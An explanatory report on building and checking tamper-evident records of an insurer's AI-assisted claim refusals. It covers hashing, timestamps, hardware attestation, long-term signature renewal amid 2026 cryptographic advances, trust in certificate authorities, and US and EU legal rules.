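With a 32-byte salt, someone who wants to test the guess "refuse" also has to guess which of 2^256 possible salts was used. Each record needs a new salt, because a patient who received a shared one could test guesses about other patients. The insurer should send the salt with the refusal letter, so that the patient can still match the record to the log if the insurer loses its copy or claims to have lost it. Separate salts for separate fields would let the patient reveal, say, the time of the approval without revealing the diagnosis.

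AEX relies on the client's nonce to make the request hard to guess, but the hash of an answer that arrives in one piece doesn't include the nonce. A short answer may therefore still be guessable unless it contains something unpredictable, such as a random ID. Chueayen suggests hashing with a secret key where privacy matters, but then outsiders can't recompute the hash without the key.

The statement's header can also leak information, so it should identify the case by the random record number rather than the claim number or the patient's name. Even then, anyone who can read the log can see how many records the insurer files and when.

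### Permanent logs and the right to erasure

EU data protection law lets people demand the erasure of their personal data in some circumstances, but an append-only log can't delete an entry. The practical compromise is to keep personal data out of the log. When the insurer has to erase a case, it deletes the file, the record and the salt, and a stranger can't learn anything from the hash left in the log.

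It is less clear that this satisfies the law, because anyone who kept a copy of the record and salt can still match them to the log entry. Chueayen tells organisations to treat request hashes as potentially personal data, which seems wise even for a salted hash of a medical file.

Erasure also destroys evidence. An insurer could delete its records early, citing privacy, and leave patients with log entries that nobody can interpret. The right to erasure has an exception for data needed in legal claims, so the insurer can usually justify keeping a record for as long as the patient could sue. Giving patients their own copy protects them better than relying on the insurer to keep the record.

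### What the EU AI Act requires

*Article 12* of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. *Obligations of providers and deployers* states that providers must keep the logs they control, and the minimum period under Article 19 is six months, according to Bernstein's *EU AI Act Article 12 evidence pack*. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose and is at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. Financial institutions subject to EU governance rules keep the logs with the documents those rules already require.

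These duties apply from August 2, 2028, to AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, and from December 2, 2027, to systems on the Act's list of high-risk uses. The insurer's claims system may not be on that list, so these duties, like the oversight duties, may not apply to it.

Even if the rules applied, an insurer that kept its logs for only six months would have deleted them a year before this patient complained. It would have to argue that six months suited the purpose of a system whose decisions patients can dispute for much longer. Article 12 also doesn't require signatures, timestamp tokens or an outside log, so a database the insurer can edit might comply.

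Sokolov, affiliated with the technology company Zetes, argues that signing and timestamping services that EU law already regulates can meet a substantial part of these duties. The insurer would sign each event, link it to the previous one by hash, and get a timestamp token for it. It would also sign a statement of the model version and policies it had deployed. Qualified signatures and tokens would have legal effect in every member state.

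The argument is convincing for the time and integrity of a record, which these services were built to protect. It is weaker for the model version, because Sokolov's threat model doesn't cover a provider that swaps models under the same name. Sokolov also accepts that a signed approval doesn't satisfy the Act's human oversight rule, since it can't show that the approval was informed. The services also need upkeep, and in April 2026 Sokolov's team had to renew a key certificate by hand after it expired in a working system.

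### Receipts that don't fit together

The patient's expert may still need a different program for each kind of receipt. AIR uses a compact binary format and accepts only Ed25519 signatures. Ardur's *Execution Receipt EAT/CWT Profile v0.1* uses the same kind of format but signs with ES256, so an AIR checker would reject Ardur's receipts. Chueayen and Guan both use JSON, a common text format, but prepare a request differently before hashing it, so the same request has different hashes in their receipts.

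The formats also record different things. Chueayen's receipt shows whether the issuer's software let a request go to the model, but contains no hash of the answer. A receipt for the patient's refused surgery would have the outcome "ALLOWED" because the request reached the model.

Chueayen's and Tsyrulnikov's formats both require checkers to reject unknown fields, which keeps the checking programs simple but prevents anyone from connecting the two formats by adding a field to one of them. The insurer can instead store each receipt unchanged inside a larger record, as in the table above, and log its hash through SCITT, which works with any format. It should also save the exact version of every specification it used, since a draft may have expired by the time a patient complains.

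## Checking a record and choosing whom to trust

Eighteen months after the refusal, the patient's lawyer hires an expert to check the insurer's record. Besides the record, the expert needs the salt, the model manifest, the version of each format specification that the insurer used, and the original medical file, prompt, recommendation and letter.

Each of the expert's seven checks can pass, fail or remain indeterminate, the same three results that European standards for validating signatures use. A wrong hash contradicts the insurer's account, but a missing certificate reply only leaves a gap in it, so calling both "invalid" would mislead a court.

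### The seven checks

The expert first checks the signatures. At least six keys signed parts of the record: those of the nonce service, the model's software, the timestamp authority, the doctor, the insurer and the log. A failed signature doesn't show whether one comma changed or the whole text. The cause is often harmless, such as a database that wrote the record out with its fields in a different order. The expert can restore the specified order or ask for an old backup. If the backup passes and the current copy fails, comparing the two will show what changed. If every signature passes, the expert knows which keys signed, but not who used them.

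The certificates must have been valid when the keys were used to sign. Ordinary software checks them against today's date and will report that many have expired, so the expert sets the date to the one in the timestamp token and uses the status replies stored in the record. Those replies show only what the certificate authority knew that day. When an authority revokes a certificate, it can also publish an "invalidity date", the day it believes the key was stolen. Suppose the doctor signed on March 3, and the authority revoked the certificate on June 1 with an invalidity date of February 15. The stored reply from March would show no problem, but a thief may already have had the key. The expert therefore also needs the later revocation list, but authorities may drop expired certificates from their lists. A pass means that nobody had reported a problem with the key, so an unnoticed theft is still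 possible.

The third check compares the receipt and the record with the model manifest. An outsider must be able to confirm that the manifest dates from before the refusal. A mismatch may mean that a different model ran, or it may be a filing error, because the manifest changes whenever the policy wording does. The expert can try the manifests from neighbouring weeks and see which line differs. If only the policy wording differs, the insurer probably attached the wrong manifest, although the patient should then ask which wording applied to the claim. If the weights differ, the insurer has much more to explain. A pass shows that the record consistently names one configuration, but not that this configuration ran.

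Hardware reports or a cryptographic proof can provide evidence that the model ran. The expert traces each report's signature to the chip maker, compares the measurement with the reference value, and looks for the receipt's key in the report. A missing key could mean that someone signed the receipt outside the trusted execution environment (TEE). An unknown measurement could mean altered software, or an ordinary update whose reference value the provider didn't keep. If a cryptographic proof fails, the expert should first check that the file is complete and the checking program is the right version. Even a valid hardware report is reliable only if nobody has physically attacked the chip, and neither kind of evidence shows that the medical file was accurate.

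To verify the time, the expert checks that the nonce service issued its number at 14:02:10, that the output depends on that number, and that the authority stamped the receipt at 14:02:41. The software's own time should fall between the two. If it is exactly one hour early, someone probably set the wrong time zone. It would be more serious if an approval had an earlier timestamp than the receipt whose hash it contains. The approval can't be older than that hash, so the expert should trust the hash and suspect the clock or the authority's key. Even if every check passes, the record can't show whether the insurer had tried the model privately beforehand.

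The approval must contain the hashes of this medical file, this recommendation and this receipt, and the registry must show that doctor-118 was the named doctor on that day. If the approval contains the hash of a recommendation from another run, the insurer may have spliced the record, or its software may have generated a new recommendation after the doctor signed, without requesting a new approval. Either way, the doctor did not approve the recommendation behind the letter. Even if the record passes these checks, the doctor may not have read the file.

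Last, the expert recomputes the log's root hash from the inclusion proof and compares it with a root that somebody outside the log saved. This works even if the log has closed, as long as the saved root survives. A mismatch may mean that the insurer supplied a proof for the wrong day, or that the log operator showed different lists to different people. The expert should also ask the nonce service how many nonces it issued for claim 20417. If it issued three and the log contains one run, the insurer has two runs to explain. This check cannot detect runs for which nobody requested a nonce.

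Even honest insurers will produce many records that fail a check. If each of the seven checks has a 1 percent chance of failing for a harmless reason, and the failures are independent, then 1 − 0.99^7, or 6.8 percent, of honest records will fail at least one. For an insurer with 10,000 refusals a year, that is about 680 records. The expert should therefore report each claim separately and explain every failure, because a single verdict on the whole record would either hide a serious problem or make a clerical error look like misconduct.

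### How a timestamp outlives a stolen key

Suppose the doctor signed the refusal on March 3, the insurer got a timestamp token the same day, and a thief copied the doctor's key on June 10. The thief can now sign a false approval and date it March 3, but can't get a timestamp token with that date, because the timestamp authority uses the current time. Once the theft is known, a checker can accept approvals with tokens from before June 10 and reject the rest, including genuine approvals without tokens, since nobody can distinguish those from the thief's forgeries.

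Chips raise a similar problem. When researchers find a flaw in a chip's firmware, the manufacturer publishes an update and changes its list of acceptable versions. If the expert checks a genuine report from March against today's list, it may fail because of a flaw published in September. The insurer should therefore store the manufacturer's list with the report and get a timestamp token for both. The token shows that the report existed before the flaw became public, but someone who had found the flaw earlier and kept it secret could still have forged the report.

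The token itself depends on the authority's key and on the algorithms behind it, so it ages too. Bayer, Haber and Stornetta proposed the remedy in 1992, and an internet standard from 2007, the Evidence Record Syntax, sets out a format for it. Before the old token becomes unreliable, the archive gets a new one that covers it. What the new token must cover depends on which part is weakening:

- If the signature algorithm is weakening, or the authority's certificate is about to expire, the archive hashes the old token and has the hash stamped with a stronger algorithm.
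- If the hash function is weakening, the archive must hash the original files again with a better function, together with all the old tokens, and have the result stamped. Stamping only the old hash wouldn't help, because someone might later find a different file with the same old hash.

An expert who receives the record in ten years starts with the newest token, which software of that time can check. It proves that the previous token already existed when nobody could forge it, and the expert works back in this way to the day of the refusal. Renewal takes little work because a Merkle tree lets one token cover a million records. But the archive can't repair a missed renewal. If it stamps an old token after forgery has become possible, the new token can't rule out that the old one was forged before it was stamped.

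Replacing the hash function also requires the original files, so an insurer that has deleted the medical file and kept only its hash can't renew the record this way.

### What the RSA results mean for old records

RSA, one of the oldest kinds of digital signature, is secure only if nobody can factor a very large number, whose size is the key length, into its two primes. Two factoring records were set within 16 days in September 2026 (Ivezic, 2026, *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*). For the second, Weis factored an 896-bit challenge number with the help of Anthropic's model Claude (Weis, 2026, *RSA-896*). Claude adapted existing factoring software to run on GPUs, and the run took ten days and about 30 GPU-years (Eisele, 2026, *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?*). That is equivalent to about 1,100 GPUs working at once.

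The usual rough formula for the best public method on ordinary computers shows how much harder longer keys are. To factor a number N, the work grows in proportion to

exp(1.923 × (ln N)^(1/3) × (ln ln N)^(2/3))

By this formula, a 1,024-bit key takes about 30 times as much work as Weis's number. That is about 900 GPU-years, or ten months on the same 1,100 GPUs. A 2,048-bit key takes about 35 billion times as much work as Weis's number, or about a trillion GPU-years, so Ivezic is right to call it out of reach of ordinary computers.

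In *Google DeepMind’s AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*, Kovacs (2026) reported in November that the agents, working with cryptographers, had found ways to forge signatures and factor 1,024-bit RSA keys with less computation, while 2,048-bit keys remained secure. One forgery still took four billion requests, according to the headline of a Russian report by Antipov (2026), *Четыре миллиарда запросов ради одной подделки*. According to the report, the computation required fell by a factor of 3.5.

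No competent insurer would use a 1,024-bit key today, so these results matter more as a warning about how abruptly factoring can advance. The public factoring record rose by 61 bits between 2009 and 2020, stayed there for six years, and then rose by 67 bits in one month. An archive that schedules its renewals by extending the old trend could renew too late.

### The warnings of December 2026

The threat to newer signatures may be more urgent. On December 2, 2026, three US government cybersecurity bodies, ONCD, NSA, and CISA, announced that American AI companies had reported discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use. The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed that each had found weaknesses in the underlying mathematics while testing unreleased models. They didn't name the affected algorithms, but they moved the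 migration of their own systems, which had been several years away, up to the first half of 2027.

The NSA's advisory tells operators to look for algorithms on a list that includes most elliptic curves, which allow signatures with much shorter keys than RSA. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, concludes from the advisory that 256-bit curves, including P-256 and the curve behind Ed25519 signatures, are probably broken or much weaker than cryptographers had believed. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, is less sure because the NSA's earlier guidance already excluded these curves, so the list might have been the same without any new attack. Hurst adds that nobody needs to settle the question before acting.

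The insurer has a particular reason to act because its record relies heavily on 256-bit curves. AIR receipts accept only Ed25519, while Intel's hardware reports and most passkeys and security keys use P-256. AMD's and Amazon's reports use the longer P-384 curve, which the NSA still allows as a stopgap. If Valsorda is right, a future forger with enough computing power could break these algorithms and work out the private keys from the public keys included in each record, without having to steal them. The forger could then produce a receipt, a hardware report and a doctor's approval for a refusal that never happened.

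An early timestamp would defeat this if the token doesn't rely on the same weak curves. But an expert in 2036 would also need to know when forgery first became possible, and Anthropic and OpenAI have decided not to publish their methods or exactly when they made the discoveries. That is sensible for security, but without those details, the safest course for an archive is to renew everything now.

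The long-term replacement is post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist both ordinary and quantum computers. The White House's June 2026 executive order, *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks*, sets the official US timetable. It gives the most sensitive federal systems, other than national security systems, until the end of 2030 to use post-quantum methods for agreeing on encryption keys and until the end of 2031 to use them for signatures. It also calls for a rule that would require covered federal contractors to comply by the end of 2030. New purchases for national security systems must be quantum-resistant from January 1, 2027 (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*).

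None of these dates binds a private insurer as such, but a record signed in December 2026 and kept for ten years will outlast the signature deadline by five years. By then, a court may reasonably question whether to trust an algorithm that the government had told its own agencies to stop using.

The new signatures may also need replacing. ML-DSA, the main post-quantum signature standard, relies on the difficulty of problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. In November 2026, Anthropic published a new quantum attack on some lattice problems. In its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), the Cryptography Incident Review Group found that, against the actual standards, the attack would take vastly more computation than older attacks that are already impractical. But the group expects improvements, and it recommends combining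 schemes based on different mathematics and building systems in which each scheme is easy to replace. NIST (2026) remains confident in its standards and wants organisations to adopt them faster.

An archive can follow this advice more easily than a website can. It could get one token signed with ML-DSA and another signed with SLH-DSA, a NIST standard that depends only on hash functions. SLH-DSA signatures are at least 7,856 bytes long, which is a lot to send in every web connection but negligible when one signature covers a million records. If no timestamp authority offers either algorithm yet, the insurer can use Valsorda's stopgaps, P-384 or 3,072-bit RSA. It can also print a root hash in a newspaper. This old method uses no signature, and the NSA's list includes no hash functions.

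### Six parties the patient has to trust

Sound algorithms don't help if the party behind a key is dishonest or careless. A single record depends on at least six such parties:

| Trust root | What it vouches for | What could happen if it fails | Who keeps it honest now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certificate authority | That a key belongs to the insurer or provider | A stranger signs as the insurer | Browser makers, for websites; state supervisors, for qualified certificates |
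| Chip maker | That a hardware report is genuine | A forged report passes | Outside researchers and its own reputation |
| Cloud operator | That the machine was in a guarded building | Someone attacks the chip unseen | Auditors it hires, and large customers |
| Identity registry | That doctor-118 is the named doctor | A script signs as the doctor | Often only the insurer |
| Timestamp authority | The date of a hash | Backdated records pass | State supervisors in the EU; a second authority |
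| Log operator | That everyone sees the same list | The patient and the regulator see different lists | Anyone who compares root hashes |

Suppose each of the six has a 1 percent chance of failing over ten years. The chance that at least one fails is 1 − 0.99^6, or 5.9 percent. If the insurer used two independent parties for each role, and the evidence held as long as one of each pair was honest, the chance would fall to about 0.06 percent. Two timestamp authorities and two logs are easy to arrange. Using two chip makers would mean running the model on different hardware and getting the same answer, which is much harder.

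The calculation also assumes that the parties fail independently. Intel, AMD, NVIDIA, Amazon, Google and Microsoft are all American companies, so one government could put pressure on all of them. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* raises the possibility that a US authority could secretly compel a cloud company to cooperate or a chip maker to hand over keys, though it describes the part about chip makers as speculative. A refused surgery claim is an unlikely target, but a foreign government that relied on such records for its own decisions would have more reason to worry.

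### How browser makers police certificate authorities

A certificate authority loses most of its business if browser makers remove it from their lists of trusted roots. In 2015, Google found in the public logs that Symantec, then one of the largest authorities, had issued a certificate for google.com without permission. Two years later, Chrome's engineers reported that Symantec had failed to supervise partners that issued certificates in its name. The engineers believed that at least 30,000 certificates were affected, while Symantec called the claim exaggerated and put the number at 127. Chrome withdrew its trust in stages and finished in October 2018. By then, Symantec had sold its certificate business to DigiCert.

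In June 2024, Google announced that Chrome would stop trusting new website certificates from the authority Entrust, citing six years of compliance failures and broken promises to improve rather than a major breach. Chrome continued to accept certificates that public logs had timestamped by November 11, 2024, so existing customers had time to move. Using the log's date mattered because an authority can write any date into a certificate. In 2016, Mozilla found that another authority, WoSign, had backdated certificates to evade a ban on an ageing hash function.

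Browser makers can retire algorithms in the same way. Google announced in *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026), published the day after the NSA's advisory, that from March 15, 2027, Chrome will stop trusting authorities whose own keys use P-256. According to Hurst's *Why your CA is about to have a busy December* (2026), about one in four unexpired web certificates comes from such an authority, although nearly all of them will expire before the deadline. As Martin points out in *Chrome to ditch widely used cryptography as rumors of 'break' circulate* (2026), Google didn't explain why it had singled out P-256. One company can thus change a large part of the web's security in about three months, without a vote or a full explanation.

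The rule doesn't apply to private certificate authorities that an organisation adds to Chrome, so if the insurer's internal authority uses P-256, it won't have to change for any browser.

### Who could play that part for AI records

Browser makers can enforce certificate rules effectively because their software checks every certificate automatically, rejects bad ones at once, and acts for the user instead of the website. Nobody is in that position for AI records. A court sees only the few disputes that reach it, and a patient who rejects an insurer's record still won't get the surgery the insurer refused. The best candidate is probably an insurance regulator that requires a valid record with every refusal and runs the checking software itself, because it could penalize the insurer for a bad record. It would then have to choose which chip makers, registries and logs to trust, and few insurance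 regulators have staff who could do this.

The EU has a partial model in its official lists of trust services. Each member state publishes a list of the companies it supervises, and an independent body must audit those companies at least every two years. The lists include each service's history, so an expert can check whether a timestamp authority had qualified status on the day of the refusal. Since 2024, the law has provided for qualified archives and for qualified electronic ledgers, whose entries are legally presumed to be intact and in the right order. The lists could therefore cover the certificate authority, the timestamp authority, the log and the archive, but they don't cover chip makers, cloud operators or the insurer's list of doctors.

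Government supervision does not guarantee that a company is trustworthy, as DigiNotar showed, and governments can be slower than browser makers to remove a company from their trusted lists. When the EU decided to make browsers recognise website certificates from companies on its lists, browser makers and many security researchers objected that this could prevent browser makers from quickly removing a dangerous company.

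Another option is to pay outside firms to check AI systems. DSIT's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), a policy paper from the previous British government, counted more than 524 companies in the UK's AI assurance market, worth about £1.01 billion in 2024. It forecast growth to more than £18.8 billion by 2035 if barriers to AI adoption fall. But independent assurance firms were a relatively small part of this market. Such firms could inspect what signatures don't cover, like the doctor's workload or how the insurer enrols keys. Their weakness is that the company under inspection usually chooses and pays them. DigiNotar and Symantec both failed after auditors had examined them.

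The industry could also write its own rules. Certificate issuers voted for shorter certificate lifetimes knowing that the browser makers in the same forum could impose the change anyway. The groups now writing formats for AI records have no member with that power. Chip makers also set their own rules without such a member, and they have declared physical attacks on their TEEs out of scope.

A workable arrangement for the insurer would use supervised companies for certificates, timestamps and logs, have a medical licensing board register the doctors' keys, and let the regulator, not the insurer, choose the assurance firm. It would not cover the chip makers and cloud operators, and the only real check on them is a second source of evidence, such as re-running the model elsewhere.

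### The gatekeeping objection

Some critics object to hardware attestation even when it works, because whoever decides which devices count as genuine can shut out everyone else. Critics raised this objection to the EU's project for an app that lets people prove their age online without revealing their identity. *Attestation News* (Tsai, 2026) collects the main exchanges. The project's documentation listed checks by Google and Apple that the app and the device are approved. One critic urged the developers to drop the plan, arguing that it would deepen Europe's dependence on American companies. After a maintainer confirmed that attestation tied to hardware was mandatory, others worried about people who use Linux, alternative versions of Android, or apps they have compiled themselves.

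GrapheneOS, which makes a security-focused version of Android, argues that these systems exist to stop people from using hardware and software that Apple or Google hasn't approved, and that calling this a security feature is wrong. Banks and government services are the main adopters, so the people affected often can't go elsewhere.

The project replies that a proof of age is useless if people can copy it. A key inside protected hardware is hard to clone or move to a modified app, whereas a teenager could borrow a software key from an older friend in seconds. The same reasoning supports keeping the doctor's key in hardware.

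The reply justifies hardware keys, but not letting Google and Apple decide which operating systems are acceptable. Android phones can attest to a hardware key and identify the operating system without Google's approval service, and GrapheneOS publishes the values a checker needs to recognise its system. A checker could therefore require protected hardware and keep its own, longer list of acceptable software. Maintaining that list costs money, which is a large part of why services use Google's and Apple's lists.

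For AI records, the objection applies less to the insurer's servers than to people's phones. An insurer can choose among several chip makers and cloud companies, and it can afford a special machine. A doctor should at least be able to use a separate security key instead of an approved phone. The patient shouldn't need any approved device, because checking signatures and hashes takes only ordinary software. If patients could verify a refusal only through an app on an approved phone, whoever approves the phones would have power over the people the record is meant to protect.

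### In court

A US federal court would ask several questions about the insurer's record, and cryptography helps answer some much more than others. State courts have their own rules, many modelled on the federal ones.

The insurer first has to show that the record is authentic. Under Rule 901(b)(9) of the Federal Rules of Evidence, it can do this with evidence that a process or system produces an accurate result. Since 2017, a qualified person has been able to certify this in writing instead of testifying, and to certify a copy of a file by comparing hashes. Signatures, tokens and log proofs suit these rules well, and a court would probably admit the record on a competent expert's certificate. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* discusses a 2025 memo to the rules committee, which warned that the rule confuses authenticity with reliability. The two differ because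 an authentic record can contain a medically wrong recommendation.

The doctor's signed statement, "I read the full file," raises a different problem. It is a person's claim made outside court, so the hearsay rule applies if the insurer offers it as proof that the doctor read the file. The insurer can usually rely on the exception for business records made at the time as part of a regular practice, unless the patient shows that the circumstances make the record untrustworthy. A log of 400 approvals in one shift would help show this. The hearsay rule generally doesn't stop the patient from using the record, because a company's own statements are generally admissible against it.

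The least settled question is whether the model's recommendation is reliable enough to serve as evidence. A human expert's opinion must meet Rule 702, which requires sufficient facts, reliable methods and a reliable application of those methods to the case. A proposed Rule 707 would apply the same test to machine-generated evidence that a party offers without an expert. It would exempt "the output of basic scientific instruments", according to the wording in UIC Law Library's *Proposed New FRE 707*.

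The proposal has stalled. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) heard testimony at two hearings and received more than 70 written comments. WLF (2026), a free-market legal group, complained that "machine-generated evidence", taken literally, would include any computer printout. In June 2026, the committee that oversees federal court rules sent the proposal back for revision and further study, according to the law firm Proskauer. Lexvisio (2026) reported that a conference with technical experts would follow on October 15. Even before the June decision, Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version of the rule was more than three years from taking effect.

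If Rule 707 took effect, it would probably matter only if the insurer used the recommendation as proof that the surgery was unnecessary. The attestation record would then help show which facts the model received and which method the insurer used. It couldn't show that the method is reliable; the insurer would need test results on similar claims for that. If the insurer offered the recommendation only to show what the doctor saw before signing, the court wouldn't be treating it as an expert opinion, and the new test shouldn't apply.

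Courts have good reason to be cautious about computer records. From 2000, English criminal courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence to the contrary. Over the following years, the Post Office prosecuted hundreds of branch operators over shortfalls recorded by its accounting system, Horizon, which turned out to be faulty. Signing every Horizon entry would have preserved the false figures and made them look more convincing, but it would also have made it harder to alter branch accounts remotely without leaving a trace.

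If the insurer should have expected a lawsuit but lost the prompt because it failed to take reasonable steps to preserve it, and nothing can replace it, a federal court can order measures to make up for the harm to the patient. The court can tell the jury to presume that the prompt was unfavourable to the insurer only if it finds that the insurer meant to deprive the patient of it. Intent is hard to prove, but a log entry with the prompt's hash would at least show that the prompt existed and when the insurer had it.
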